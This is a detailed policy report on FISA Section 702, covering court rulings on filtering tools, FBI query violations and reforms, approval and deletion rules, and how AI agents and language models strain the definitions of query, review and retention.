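The NSA has a reasonable case for the practice. Its staff have already judged that these foreigners are worth monitoring, so checking whether their identifiers appear in other collected data is an obvious next step. It may also produce fewer pointless searches than analysts working from hunches. The weakness is its reliance on policies that the executive branch can change without asking the court. Even if the two definitions match today, the next revision could make them differ.

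The court's published account does not reveal who first noticed the problem, how long the system had been running or whether the NSA kept usable records of the searches. The court ordered more reports but did not require the NSA to stop. In the same opinion, it approved the agencies' procedures for another year.

### The March 2026 ruling

On March 17, 2026, a FISC judge renewed the Section 702 program for a year and objected to tools that several agencies use to filter the data. The opinion remains classified, so public knowledge of it comes from press reports, statements by members of Congress and unclassified talking points that the administration sent to lawmakers.

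According to The New York Times, which broke the story on April 9, the court held that narrowing results to an American's messages effectively turns a search about a foreign target into a U.S.-person query, so the agencies must redesign the tools. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* relays these details without independent confirmation, but it quotes the talking points directly. They give a milder account, in which the court found that the "proposed approach" for certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies".

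Senator Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, instead wrote to colleagues about "major compliance problems" that bear directly on Americans' constitutional rights. Both descriptions could be accurate if the agencies had asked the court to approve an approach they were already using.

The press reports name the FBI, the NSA and the CIA. According to the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using "another, similar filtering tool" after it shut down the participants filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The public does not know whether this tool is the rebuilt participants filter or a separate one. If it is the rebuilt filter, recording each use was not enough to satisfy the judge. The oversight board's favorable account of the rebuilt filter, which appeared two weeks after the ruling, doesn't answer the question because it covers only procedures the court had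 approved by 2025.

Some press coverage also confused the ruling with a secret legal interpretation of Section 702 that Wyden has warned about. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that the two are unrelated.

The administration had until April 16 to appeal or correct the problems. It appealed at least in part, according to a written question from Senator Alex Padilla to Attorney General Todd Blanche. WIRED reported this in October, as summarized in VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026). Wyden wrote in the spring that the administration had not fixed the problems, and no agency has publicly shown since then that it has redesigned its tools.

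The dispute over the ruling's secrecy has continued almost since the court issued it. Federal law requires the government to review significant FISC opinions for release, and the administration's documentation sets a 180-day limit. At the end of April, the Senate agreed to extend Section 702 for 45 days. In return for Wyden's cooperation, Intelligence Committee leaders Tom Cotton and Mark Warner asked the administration to release the opinion within 15 days, The Intercept (2026) reported. In May, Wyden's office said the administration had ignored the request.

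In July, Blanche answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would declassify the opinion by the 180-day deadline. The deadline passed on September 13 with no release, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then gave the administration until November 6 to explain the delay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, says it sued ODNI for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on November 24. The opinion was still classified then.

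The government may have good reasons to redact parts of the ruling, since a detailed description of a search tool could help the people it is used to find. It could still publish the legal reasoning, as ODNI did in 2025 when it released the court's account of the participants filter with the system's name blacked out. That would let Congress see how the court defines a search before it votes on renewing the program.

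### When sorting results becomes a search

The government's basic position is that a filter only sorts what a lawful search has already found. The Justice Department did not at first regard filtering results as a separate query, according to the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason (2026). The FISC's 2023 reasoning on processing partly supports this view because it treats everything from entering a term to returning the results as one action.

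Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that the FBI's filters drew on information agents had already pulled "from the bigger pile" of Section 702 data, but that it was unclear how an agent identified Americans in the lists. She still objects that agents can use the filters to find an American's messages without following the rules for doing so. She wants Congress to define "query" as any search made to find an American's information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved".

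The disagreement is over whether the law should depend on how the software works or on what the user gets from it. The Justice Department's 2025 finding depended on how the FBI's system worked, because the filter sent a new request to the raw data. Engineers could have avoided that request by keeping the first results in memory and hiding every message that did not involve the supplier, and the agent would have seen the same screen. A rule that treats these two designs differently is easy to escape, even by accident, if an engineer is only trying to make the page faster.

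If the Times described the 2026 ruling correctly, the court looked at the effect instead. That covers both designs, but it makes it harder to tell what counts as a search. An agent groups the supplier's messages together by clicking the "sender" column in a table of results, or by scrolling down to the letter H. If each of these actions needed a lawyer's approval, agents could hardly read their results.

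A workable compromise would treat selecting a particular person as a query about that person, but not actions that rearrange all the results. An agent could then sort by sender without a justification, but would need one to pick the supplier from a menu. Goitein's definition would go further because it depends on the agent's purpose, which is harder to log than a click.

Language models make even this compromise difficult to apply. Suppose an analyst makes a lawful search for the Karachi account, gives the 500 resulting emails to a model and asks what the Houston supplier has offered to sell. The model answers with a summary about one American. Neither the analyst nor the model has gone back to the raw data since the first search, and unless the agency saves the conversation, no log contains the supplier's name. The question is not a new query under a rule based only on the software's request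 to the database, but it is a U.S.-person query under a rule based on the effect.

The analyst could also ask the model which of the target's correspondents looks most like a smuggler. The model would then choose the name, so a rule that covered only names that analysts choose would miss this request.

### Why the rules missed these tools

In each well-documented case, the agency had applied its safeguard to one step, but another part of the system did the same thing without it. The NSA checked phone numbers when analysts searched the archive, but not when software compared them with incoming records. The FBI asked users for a justification on the search form, but they could open an American's correspondence from a menu on the results page without giving one. The NSA wrote its querying standard for analysts who would choose each term with Section 702 in mind, but its matching system used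 terms that staff had approved for another program.

The inspector general found a smaller version of the same failure in the FBI's system for written justifications. From late 2021, agents could run a U.S.-person query and didn't have to enter a reason until the system was about to display the results. Reviewers discovered that some agents had reached the contents by other routes and never entered a reason. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search, which closed those routes.

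The searches could have gone unrecorded without bad faith. The engineer who added the participants filter in 2014 probably thought of it as a convenience, and no querying procedures existed then to suggest otherwise. When Congress later required such procedures, the FBI applied them to what it already recognized as searches. A legal review of the search form would not have found the filter menu.

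Because the participants filter did not record its queries, reviewers who checked samples of logged queries could not find them, and the unrecorded queries could not affect the official error rates. Since 2024 the Justice Department has reviewed every FBI query about an American, but it relies on the FBI to identify them. More audits of the same records would not have exposed the filter. In both 2009 and 2024, lawyers found the problem by visiting the agency and learning how a tool worked.

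One remedy is to put the check on the raw data itself, so that every retrieval by identifier creates a record, whether it comes from a search form, a menu, an alert or an AI agent. That would have recorded the participants filter's queries and could do the same for the NSA's matching system. It would also have covered the alert list, if the check applied to incoming records as well as stored ones.

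A check on the database cannot detect when someone filters results already in memory or asks a language model about them. The agency can detect these actions only by recording what users do after the search. The FBI's internal auditors have started to examine such actions, including sorting, some filtering and searching within results.

AI agents add a further difficulty because they can make their own tools. If the analyst's 500 emails are in a file, an agent might write a few lines of code to extract every message from the supplier, run it once and delete it. A reviewer eventually saw the FBI's menu because it existed for ten years, but an agent's filter may exist for only a few seconds, and no lawyer can review it before it runs. To find out later that a search had taken place, the agency would need to keep the agent's code and intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

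## Justifying, approving and recording a search

When an agency does recognize an operation as a search, detailed rules apply. All four agencies use the same test, the query standard, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court restated in March 2025. A search of raw data must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information, which means that:

- the person conducting the search must have the purpose of retrieving foreign intelligence;
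- that person must have a specific factual basis to believe that the search is reasonably likely to retrieve it;
- the search must be reasonably tailored to retrieve it without unnecessarily retrieving other information.

The standard covers searches about foreigners as well as Americans, with exceptions for tasks such as testing a system, obeying a court order or marking spam. Another exception lets the NSA search using the details of foreigners who want to enter the United States, even if it has no other facts about them. When a search term identifies an American, the agencies also require a written reason and a record, and the FBI and the NSA require approval from someone other than the searcher.

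### Terms that identify an American

*Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) defines a U.S.-person term as one that is reasonably likely to identify a specific American, alone or in combination with other information. A name, phone number or street address can qualify. A product name such as "Boeing 737" does not, so an analyst may search for it without the extra steps, but a car model combined with a license plate number does.

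The FBI often does not know a person's nationality, so it goes by location. It presumes that someone known to be in the United States is a U.S. person, and that someone who is abroad, or whose location is unknown, is not. In the invented case, an FBI agent may at first know the Houston supplier only as a free email address in the Karachi target's contact list, and would presume that its owner is not a U.S. person. Once the agent reads a message with a Houston street address in the signature, searching for that email address requires a written reason and an approval.

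### Who writes the reason and who approves it

An FBI agent must write down the specific facts behind a search for an American before running it. A supervisor or attorney with access to raw data must then approve the search, unless it could help avert a threat to life or serious bodily harm. ODNI's public fact sheet, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, describes this as requiring an attorney's approval, but the FBI's procedures also accept a supervisor's.

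Some searches need more senior approval. Except in emergencies, only the FBI's Deputy Director may approve a term that identifies an elected official, a candidate, a political appointee, a journalist, a political or news organization, or a prominent member of a political organization. An FBI attorney must approve terms that identify a religious organization or someone prominent in it. Political appointees may not take part in these approvals. When the FBI searches for a member of Congress, its director must promptly notify congressional leaders and the member, unless that would impede an investigation.

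An NSA analyst who wants to search message content for an American must send a statement of facts to the agency's Office of General Counsel, which approves the search term in advance. CIA and NCTC analysts must also supply a statement of facts, but the FISC's account of their rules does not mention advance approval.

For every U.S.-person search, the FBI records the term, the date and the user, and it must keep these records for at least five years so that the Justice Department and ODNI can check them. It also records the statement of facts and the approval. Justice Department lawyers later review every U.S.-person search by the FBI, the NSA and the CIA.

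### One request that passes and one that fails

Suppose the FBI has an open, full national security investigation into the Karachi target's purchasing network. An agent lawfully searches the target's account and finds two messages. On March 3 the target asked the Houston supplier for pressure sensors that need an export license, and on March 5 the supplier offered to ship them through Dubai without one. The agent cites both messages in asking to search for the supplier's address from March 1 onward.

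This request should pass. It seeks foreign intelligence, because its purpose is to stop the spread of weapons technology. The two messages are specific facts about this supplier, and they suggest that more messages about the shipment exist. Limiting the search to one address and a start date excludes most of what the FBI doesn't need. Because the supplier is American, the information must also be *necessary* to countering the threat, not merely related to it. Information about what the supplier has shipped to a weapons buyer, and by what route, meets that test.

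The same FBI agent then learns that the supplier exhibited at a trade fair and asks to search for all 240 exhibitors by name, because they "may be in contact with foreign procurement agents". This request should fail. The purpose is still legitimate, but the agent has no facts suggesting that foreign targets wrote to the other 239 exhibitors. The search is also badly tailored, since common names would bring up the messages of unrelated people. If the target's emails mentioned three of the exhibitors as possible sellers, the agent could justify searches for those three.

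### Batch jobs and searches for crimes

The trade-fair request is a batch job, in which a user runs many terms under a single justification. An FBI attorney must approve every batch job except in emergencies. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, reports that in the first half of 2021 the FBI ran about 1.9 million terms related to potential victims of foreign hackers who were trying to break into critical infrastructure, and that the Justice Department found these searches complied with the rules. The attacks presumably gave the FBI facts that connected the terms to a foreign threat, which the trade fair does not. The FBI counts each term in a batch as a separate query, so a single operation can dominate a year's statistics.

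If the FBI agent suspected the supplier only of tax fraud, RISAA would forbid the search. The exception used most has been for finding evidence that prosecutors must give to defendants. Between April 2024 and mid-March 2025, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received notices of 471 U.S.-person searches for that purpose and none under the exception for threats to life.

The ban replaced a weaker rule from 2018, which required the FBI to get a FISC order before it read the results of certain searches for evidence of crime. The FBI never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several violations of the rule. When the department told the court that the FBI had run no such searches about Americans in a three-month period, the court replied that this "strains credulity".

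### The FBI's record from 2017 to 2022

For several years after Congress passed Section 702, Justice Department reviewers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. From about 2016 they found a growing number of violations and attributed many of them to basic misunderstandings of the query standard, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In some cases staff used one justification to search for a whole group, for example by searching a list of names to see whether the data held anything derogatory about those people. Batch jobs made this easy, and one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

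In one batch of searches in March 2017, the FBI used more than 70,000 identifiers connected with people who had access to its buildings, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article. In October 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The judge, James Boasberg, had no such objection to the procedures as written. He was concerned about the large number of unjustified searches for Americans and about gaps in the FBI's records. The records did not show which search terms identified Americans, and the FBI, unlike the other three agencies, did not require staff to write down why they were searching for an American.

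Outside lawyers whom the court had appointed to advise it proposed requiring staff to write down their reasons for a search before reading the results. The court endorsed the idea, but the government appealed.

On appeal, the government argued that because the FBI logged every search term, it had a record of every U.S.-person term. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review rejected this in *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018* (2019) because the FBI could not pick out the searches about Americans from its log, and so could not give Congress or the court a list of them, or even a representative sample. The judges required FBI staff to mark whether each term identified a U.S. person, as far as was reasonably feasible, but did not expect them to investigate every name exhaustively. They left the constitutional question undecided because the FBI had to rewrite its procedures anyway.

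The FBI then changed its software. Users had to label each term, and if they marked it as American, the system hid any Section 702 content until they gave a reason. They could write one or pick from a menu of common situations, such as "an individual in contact with a target".

FBI staff continued to violate the rules. They ran one batch search on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and another on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also searched for members of Congress and for people suspected of involvement in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. The inspector general reports that in all these cases staff lacked specific facts suggesting that the search would find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

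The protest batch covered 133 people, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The FBI at first defended the search, then reversed its position after Justice Department reviewers found no specific connection to terrorism. The same article reports more than 20,000 searches related to January 6, and more than 278,000 improper searches in total between 2020 and early 2022. The FBI blamed confusion about the rules, which fits the opposing politics of the people searched better than a partisan motive does. But that confusion still exposed thousands of people to searches the rules were meant to prevent.

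Reviewers also found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches in 2021. Staff had failed to mark an American's identifier as American in over 90 percent of them. These errors hid the searches from reviewers looking for U.S.-person terms and removed the extra protections.

In September 2021 the FISC called the problems "substantial and persistent" and the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". It also doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts.

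### Software defaults and rules for people

Many of the improper searches happened because staff did not know they were searching intercepted messages, rather than through bad legal judgment. One FBI system let staff search many databases at once, and it included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The FBI designed it this way so that nobody would overlook a threat. More training in the query standard would not have prevented these searches, because the staff did not realize that the standard applied.

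The FBI's remedies from 2019 onward therefore included changes to the software as well as rules for its staff.

| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Users label each term and give a reason before they see results about an American | Software prompt, which relies on the user's answer |
| June and August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in | Software default |
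| June 2021 | An FBI attorney approves batches of 100 or more searches | Rule for people |
| Fall 2021 | Users must write the reason in their own words | Software prompt, which relies on the user's answer |
| 2022 | Staff complete annual training to keep their access | Rule for people |
| March 2022 | Senior officials approve searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians | Rule for people |
| 2023 | Staff who repeatedly run improper searches through negligence face escalating penalties | Rule for people |
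| September 2023 | The FBI removes FISA data from the system that searched many databases at once | Software restriction |
| April 2024 | RISAA requires a supervisor or attorney to approve every U.S.-person search | Rule for people |

The opt-in default is the most dependable of these changes against accidental searches, because the system leaves the data out unless the user chooses to include it. But an FBI agent may forget to include the data when it matters, so the FBI added a reminder for users who leave it out. RISAA later wrote the default into law.

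Attorney approval can catch deliberate searches that rest on poor reasoning. A default cannot stop these, because the person who compiled a list of protesters or donors would have opted in. A lawyer with no stake in the investigation could have asked what connected each person to a foreign threat. But a lawyer reviewing a long list under pressure may approve the whole category without checking each name.

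### What the falling numbers show

The FBI counted 119,383 U.S.-person searches in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The total more than halved in 2023, fell to 5,518 in 2024 and rose to 7,413 in 2025. Each year's count runs from December to November.

The decline in batch jobs fits the timing of this fall better than the opt-in default or RISAA's approval rule does. The FBI introduced the opt-in default in mid-2021, before the first of these years began, so it cannot explain the fall. RISAA's approval rule came too late to explain the first halving. Based on figures in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 2025 opinion, FBI attorneys approved 153 batch jobs between March and November 2022, 62 in the following year and 13 in the year after that.

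The sharpest drop came in the fall of 2023, when batch jobs fell from 11 in one quarter to one in the next. That September, the FBI had removed FISA data from the system that included the tool for running them. Losing a convenient way to search the data in batches may therefore have reduced the count as much as any instruction to staff did. This is an inference from the dates, and the court's figures don't show how many terms each batch contained. Attorney approval probably also helped, because staff who must explain a list to a lawyer have a reason to shorten it or not submit it.

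CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that critics and supporters of the program disagree about what the search totals show since 2024, when Congress made 56 changes. Goitein (2026) testified in January that the searches the FBI failed to track could make the true total much higher. Among the searches the FBI did record, the share that reviewers judge improper has fallen to about 1 percent.

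Some officials worry that the number of searches about Americans has fallen too far. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they were highly concerned that staff were not running searches they should, and that the FBI could miss a critical threat as a result. The inspector general did not investigate the causes. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI staff searched Section 702 data in the year after RISAA, averaging between two and four searches about Americans each. Whether that is too few depends on how many searches were justified before the reforms, which nobody has measured.

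Only 28 percent of the remaining searches returned any data in 2025, according to Briefly's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. Since the standard requires a search to be "reasonably likely" to retrieve foreign intelligence, this low rate raises doubt about how specific the written facts are. The FBI receives data on only a small share of the program's targets, which explains some of the empty results, because even an agent with good facts may find that another agency holds the relevant messages. But an agent who knows how little the FBI holds should take that into account when predicting what a search will find.

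### Whether a judge should approve these searches

At present nobody outside the executive branch approves a search for an American in advance. The main legal challenge to this is the case of Hasbajrami, a permanent resident and therefore a U.S. person. The FBI arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to fly to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only while he was in prison that some of its evidence derived from warrantless Section 702 collection. He withdrew his plea, lost a motion to exclude the evidence, pleaded guilty again and appealed.

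In 2019 the appeals court approved the collection but ruled that each later search must be reasonable in its own right. The Congressional Research Service explains that this ruling relied partly on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully take a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it. The appeals court did not have enough facts to decide whether the searches about Hasbajrami were lawful, so it sent the case back.

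In February 2025 the trial court ruled that the searches had required a warrant. The government had relied on a foreign intelligence exception, which applies when the purpose goes well beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would be highly likely to hinder the collection of time-sensitive information. The court accepted that the government met the first condition but found that it had failed to show the second, because the searches took place over many months. It called the idea that a warrant would have frustrated them "simply inconceivable". The court allowed the evidence anyway, because officers in 2011 had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. The case returned to the appeals court, where it was still pending in March 2026.

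The FISC, by contrast, judges the searches "in the context of the [Section 702] program as a whole" and does not ask whether each one would qualify for an exception to the warrant requirement.

The disagreement is over whether lawful possession of a message includes the right to look for it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Section 702: Why Do We Need It?* that it does, and compares a search to the FBI's use of tax returns that the government already holds. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the law requires taxpayers to send their returns to the government, whereas the Houston supplier wrote to a customer, and the government could not have collected the supplier's account directly without probable cause. The phone in *Riley* is a closer parallel, although the police there took the phone from the person they wanted to investigate.

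The program-wide approach has some merit, since in 2018 it led the FISC to find that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment without any defendant having to bring a case. But the court acted only after tens of thousands of improper searches, and the searches of protesters and donors came after its ruling. A judge who reviewed each request would have had a chance to stop such searches beforehand.

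The agencies' strongest practical argument against a warrant rule is that staff usually search for Americans early in an investigation, before they can establish probable cause or show a court that the matter is urgent, as Christopher Wray explained when he was the FBI's director. ODNI similarly says these searches are often the first step in detecting a threat. A warrant rule could also block searches meant to protect people. The FBI could not have shown probable cause against the potential hacking victims in its 2021 batches, because they were not suspects.

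The delay a warrant would cause depends on what triggers the requirement. If the FBI had needed a warrant for every search, it would have had to make about 7,400 applications in 2025. If it had needed one only to read the results, agents would have learned at once whether anything existed, and the 28 percent figure implies about 2,100 applications, or fewer if one could cover several searches for the same person. Even 2,100 is several times the number of individual targets for whom the FISC now makes probable-cause findings, so the court would need more judges or a faster procedure. An emergency exception, like the one RISAA has for internal approvals, would cover the most urgent cases, and many searches about victims could be done with their consent. But none of these measures would help when an early lead is real but falls short of probable cause, so Congress would have to accept that the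 FBI would sometimes not read the messages in those cases.

Three bills in the current Congress, S. 3893, S. 4082 and H.R. 7901, would require a warrant for access to Americans' information in Section 702 data. H.R. 8035 would extend the program unchanged. If Congress does not act and the appeals court upholds the Hasbajrami ruling, the FISC could continue to allow searches without a warrant while trial judges in New York and neighboring states exclude what those searches find. Some commentators doubt that the ruling would change much, since the government could usually argue that waiting for a warrant would mean losing time-sensitive information.

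### Whether an AI agent can give the reason

The query standard requires a purpose and a factual basis from "the person conducting the query". Under the FBI's procedures, only personnel who complete annual training may search raw data, and "personnel" means employees, contractors and others who work under the bureau's direction. Software fits none of these descriptions. An AI agent can draft the statement of facts, but its legal author must be the person whose identifier goes into the search record, and that person must actually believe the statement.

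Whether an AI agent can find adequate facts before a search depends on where it looks. Suppose the FBI agent who lawfully opened the Karachi target's account asks an AI agent to follow up the purchasing network. The AI agent has read the messages of March 3 and March 5, so it can cite them as the reason to search for the supplier, as specifically as a human would. If the target had merely mentioned "a friend in Texas", the AI agent might suggest searching for the supplier because small exporters in Houston often appear in smuggling cases. It would then be relying on a category of people, the same mistake as the trade-fair list, even if it wrote the reason in convincing detail.

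An AI agent may also have access to too much information when it drafts the reason for a search. If it can consult an index or stored summaries that software has built from all the raw data, it could discover that the supplier wrote to two other targets and then propose a reason to search for exactly those messages. The reason would appear in the log before the search, as the rules require, and the prediction would always come true, but the agent would already have retrieved the information that the reason was supposed to justify retrieving. To prevent this, the FBI would have to restrict the drafting software to material that the analyst has already obtained lawfully, and block its access to the index until someone approves the search.

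The purpose of the written reason also limits how much of it a machine should write. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *FISC Order In Response to Querying Violations* (2021) explains that the judges had expected that having to write a reason would make FBI staff recall their training and apply it thoughtfully before they read the results. When the FBI provided a menu of reasons, staff could meet the requirement without much thought. They could do the same with a paragraph from a language model, and this could be harder for a reviewer to detect because each paragraph would be different and would contain names, dates and a plausible argument.

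A sensible division of the work would have the AI agent collect and link to the relevant messages, and the analyst explain why they make it likely that a search will find foreign intelligence. The supervisor could then check the analyst's reasoning against the messages. This would slow the AI agent to a human pace, but only for searches about Americans, which each FBI user now runs a few times a year.

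The burden would grow if AI agents found many more Americans to search for, and there would then be pressure to approve the searches in batches. An analyst might ask for "the target's American suppliers" and have the AI agent search for fifteen addresses under that one request. An FBI attorney must approve batches run with "batch job technology or a successor tool", and an AI agent that runs many terms on a single justification fits that description well. The attorney would need to see a separate factual basis for each of the fifteen addresses, because relying on a single reason for a whole list led the FBI to search for protesters and campaign donors.

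## Deleting data on time, including copies and logs

Approval rules protect the Houston supplier's emails only when someone wants to search for them. Deleting the emails prevents all later searches of them, including searches under looser rules that a future government might adopt. Each agency's minimization procedures therefore set deadlines for destroying raw data. Software enforces most of these deadlines, and at the FBI that software has failed on a large scale.

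### The FBI's deadlines

The FBI's *Minimization Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) measure retention periods from the day the yearly certification expires, not from the day a message arrives. Suppose the FBI received an email between the Karachi target and the Houston supplier in April 2025, under a certification that took effect in late March. If nobody reviews the email, the FBI must destroy it around March 2031, almost six years after collecting it. If an agent reads it and finds nothing useful, the FBI may keep it until 2041. If the agent judges that it reasonably appears to be foreign intelligence, the FBI may keep it indefinitely.

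| Data at the FBI | How long the FBI may keep it |
|---|---|
| Raw data nobody has reviewed | 5 years after the certification expires |
| Reviewed, but not found to be foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime | 15 years after the certification expires, with restricted access after 10 |
| Foreign intelligence, information needed to understand it, or evidence of a crime | No limit |
| Americans' information in a temporary working system, not found to be useful | 5 years after the certification expires |
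| Raw data in a system used only for audits | 1 year after it enters that system |
| Encrypted data | As long as codebreakers can use it; the ordinary limits run from decryption if that is later than the certification's expiry |

The FBI may therefore keep a message three times as long if someone reads it and finds nothing in it. The longer period gives staff time to reconsider a message that a colleague dismissed. An email about pressure sensors, for example, may mean little until the FBI learns two years later what the buyer was building. But the result is odd for the supplier, whose private correspondence the FBI may keep longer because an agent found it irrelevant.

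After ten years, a search shows staff only that a matching message exists, and a senior executive must approve opening it. An executive can also extend the five-year limit for a whole category of unreviewed data if the category probably contains significant foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The executive must renew the extension each year, and the government must report it to the court.

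If the current Section 702 certification runs until March 2027, as the Brennan Center calculates, the FBI's limits would let it hold unreviewed messages until 2032, even if Congress never renews the law.

The FBI must delete some data much sooner. When it learns that a target was in the United States or is an American, it must remove what it collected from that person, unless its director or deputy director gives a written justification for keeping each specific item. It must also destroy messages that merely mention a target as soon as it recognizes them. If the collection broke the statute's limits, the FBI must delete every copy that users can reach. It may leave backup copies that only technicians can reach until they are routinely destroyed, but if it restores a system from a backup, it must make sure the deleted messages are not restored too.

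Lawsuits can delay deletion. A defendant who claims that surveillance was illegal may need messages the FBI is due to destroy, so the FBI is allowed to keep specific items temporarily for litigation. The government has redacted most of that rule. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court requires a report each December that lists every case for which an agency is preserving data and what it has preserved.

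### The 72 million undeleted items

In November 2020, the FBI updated software on a system that holds FISA data. A coding error in the update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats that had no attachments. The system wrongly kept 72,391,011 items, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Some came from six Section 702 certifications of 2015 and 2016, whose data began to reach its five-year deletion deadline around 2021. Others came from surveillance under individual court orders.

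FBI staff opened 130,514 of the items after the deletion date, and the FBI shared information from them 193 times. These figures cover all types of FISA collection, because the FBI gave the court no separate numbers for Section 702.

Staff opened only about one item in 555, so the error probably had no practical effect on most of the people concerned. A language model that summarized the whole store every night would have read all 72 million items, and information from them could have appeared in search results for years.

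The FBI first deleted the items nobody had opened. It temporarily kept the others, which only technical staff could access, to find the reports that had used them. By December 2024, 380 items remained, either because of lawsuits or because the FBI had not finished recalling a report. The court ordered another update by May 2025 and then one every 90 days until the matter was closed. The next yearly opinion, from March 2026, might show how the matter ended, but it is still classified.

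A failed deletion is easy to miss because searches still work and nobody loses a file. An agency that checks only whether its deletion program ran would probably not notice that the program skipped a type of record. Regularly searching the store for anything past its deadline would work better, and would have found these items whatever the cause.

### Markings that made unread data look reviewed

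Another failure came from the FBI's automatic alerts. One of them, "Mark Empty Products", flagged items that seemed to have no content so that staff could skip them. The deletion software may have treated any marked item as reviewed, in which case an email that nobody had opened could be kept for up to 15 years instead of five.

Some of the items marked as empty were not. An email with no text in its body still has a sender, a recipient and often a subject line. The software also misread some chats as empty after the companies that supplied them changed their formats. The FBI has since switched the alert off, but it cannot tell which items were marked by an alert and which by a person, so it does not know how much data it kept too long. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court thought the harm was probably small, since items marked as empty contain little.

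The harm would be much greater with a language model that labels every message on arrival. The NSA's definition of processing allows such labels without a search justification. If the deletion software still treated any label as a sign of review, the agency would keep the whole store for 15 years without anyone deciding to. To avoid this, an agency needs to record who or what made each mark and keep review status in a separate field that labeling software cannot change.

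### Whether a machine's reading counts as review

The FBI's procedures do not define "reviewed", but several provisions suggest it means review by a person. For example, "FBI personnel", a term that excludes software, assess whether a message is foreign intelligence, and the agents responsible for a case control how its data is marked.

The closest rule concerns searches that mark spam, which are exempt from the query standard. Messages found this way still count as unreviewed and remain subject to the five-year limit, unless someone reviews them manually or opens them through a search that does meet the standard. A bulk operation therefore does not extend how long messages may be kept, and by analogy, summarizing them with a model should not either.

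If a machine's reading counted, an agency could run a model over its store once and keep every message in it for ten more years, so the five-year limit would no longer apply to anything. If a model could also decide what "reasonably appears to be" foreign intelligence, its classifications could remove the limit on any message.

Treating machine reading as no review creates a different problem. The five-year retention period makes sense largely because people need time to get through so much material. If software has read everything within a week, that reason for keeping irrelevant messages is much weaker. The agency could fairly answer that a message's importance may emerge only later, and that the software may have misjudged it. The FBI's ten-year rule offers a way to handle both points. Messages the software marks as irrelevant could become restricted after a year or two. A search would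 then show only that a match exists, and staff would need approval to open it. Mistakes could still be corrected, and the messages would still be destroyed after five years.

AI agents make it harder to tell which data has been reviewed. Suppose an analyst's lawful search returns 500 emails, an AI agent summarizes them, and the analyst opens three to check the summary. Someone could argue that the analyst has reviewed all 500 through the agent, and the FBI could then keep 497 emails for an extra ten years even though no person had read them. The better reading is that the analyst has reviewed only three. A similar problem arises when a model flags 200 messages as foreign intelligence and an FBI agent accepts the list with one click, which removes the time limit on keeping every message in it. The procedures require "reasonable judgment" in these evaluations, and one click on a list of 200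 is hardly evidence of that.

### Search indexes and saved summaries

Deleting an email does little good if its contents remain in a search index. The FBI's retention rules apply to information the bureau keeps "in any form" and treat a word-for-word translation of an intercepted message as raw data. They do not mention embeddings, which let a search engine find text by meaning.

Embeddings look anonymous, but software can often turn them back into text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a program trained to guess the text behind an embedding, embed its guess, compare the two embeddings and correct the guess. It exactly recovered 92 percent of passages about two dozen words long. Longer texts are harder to recover, but an agency should still treat an embedding as a copy of the message and delete both on the same day. It also needs to check that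 its index software erases deleted entries, since some products only hide them until the index is next rebuilt.

Summaries are harder to delete on time because they mix sources. A model might write one paragraph about the Houston supplier from forty emails collected over four years. When the oldest ten reach their deadline, the agency must either delete the paragraph or have the model rewrite it from the other thirty. The summary therefore needs to carry a list of its source messages. Without one, the agency would not know that the paragraph contained expired data, and a purge of one target's messages would also miss it.

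An agent could properly keep the paragraph for longer if it judged that the contents reasonably appear to be foreign intelligence, but it should judge each fact separately. The supplier's offer to ship sensors through Dubai may qualify, but the supplier's divorce does not become foreign intelligence just because a model put it in the same paragraph.

### Activity logs and an agent's memory

To catch employees who misuse or leak information, the agencies record what staff do on their computers. If an FBI agent has the supplier's email open on screen, the recording may capture it. The FBI told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that it had found no raw FISA data in these logs, but that they probably contain some.

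The FBI's ordinary deletion deadlines do not apply to the logs. If the bureau notices raw data there that it would otherwise have to destroy, it must delete the data unless an authorized purpose, such as an insider-threat investigation, still requires it. It must tell the court about any data it keeps. This rule depends on someone noticing the data, and people rarely look through such logs for old emails. The FBI also had not recently enforced the required training for staff who can see the logs. The court accepted the arrangement because the amount of raw data was probably small, and ordered the FBI to report on the missing training by June 2025.

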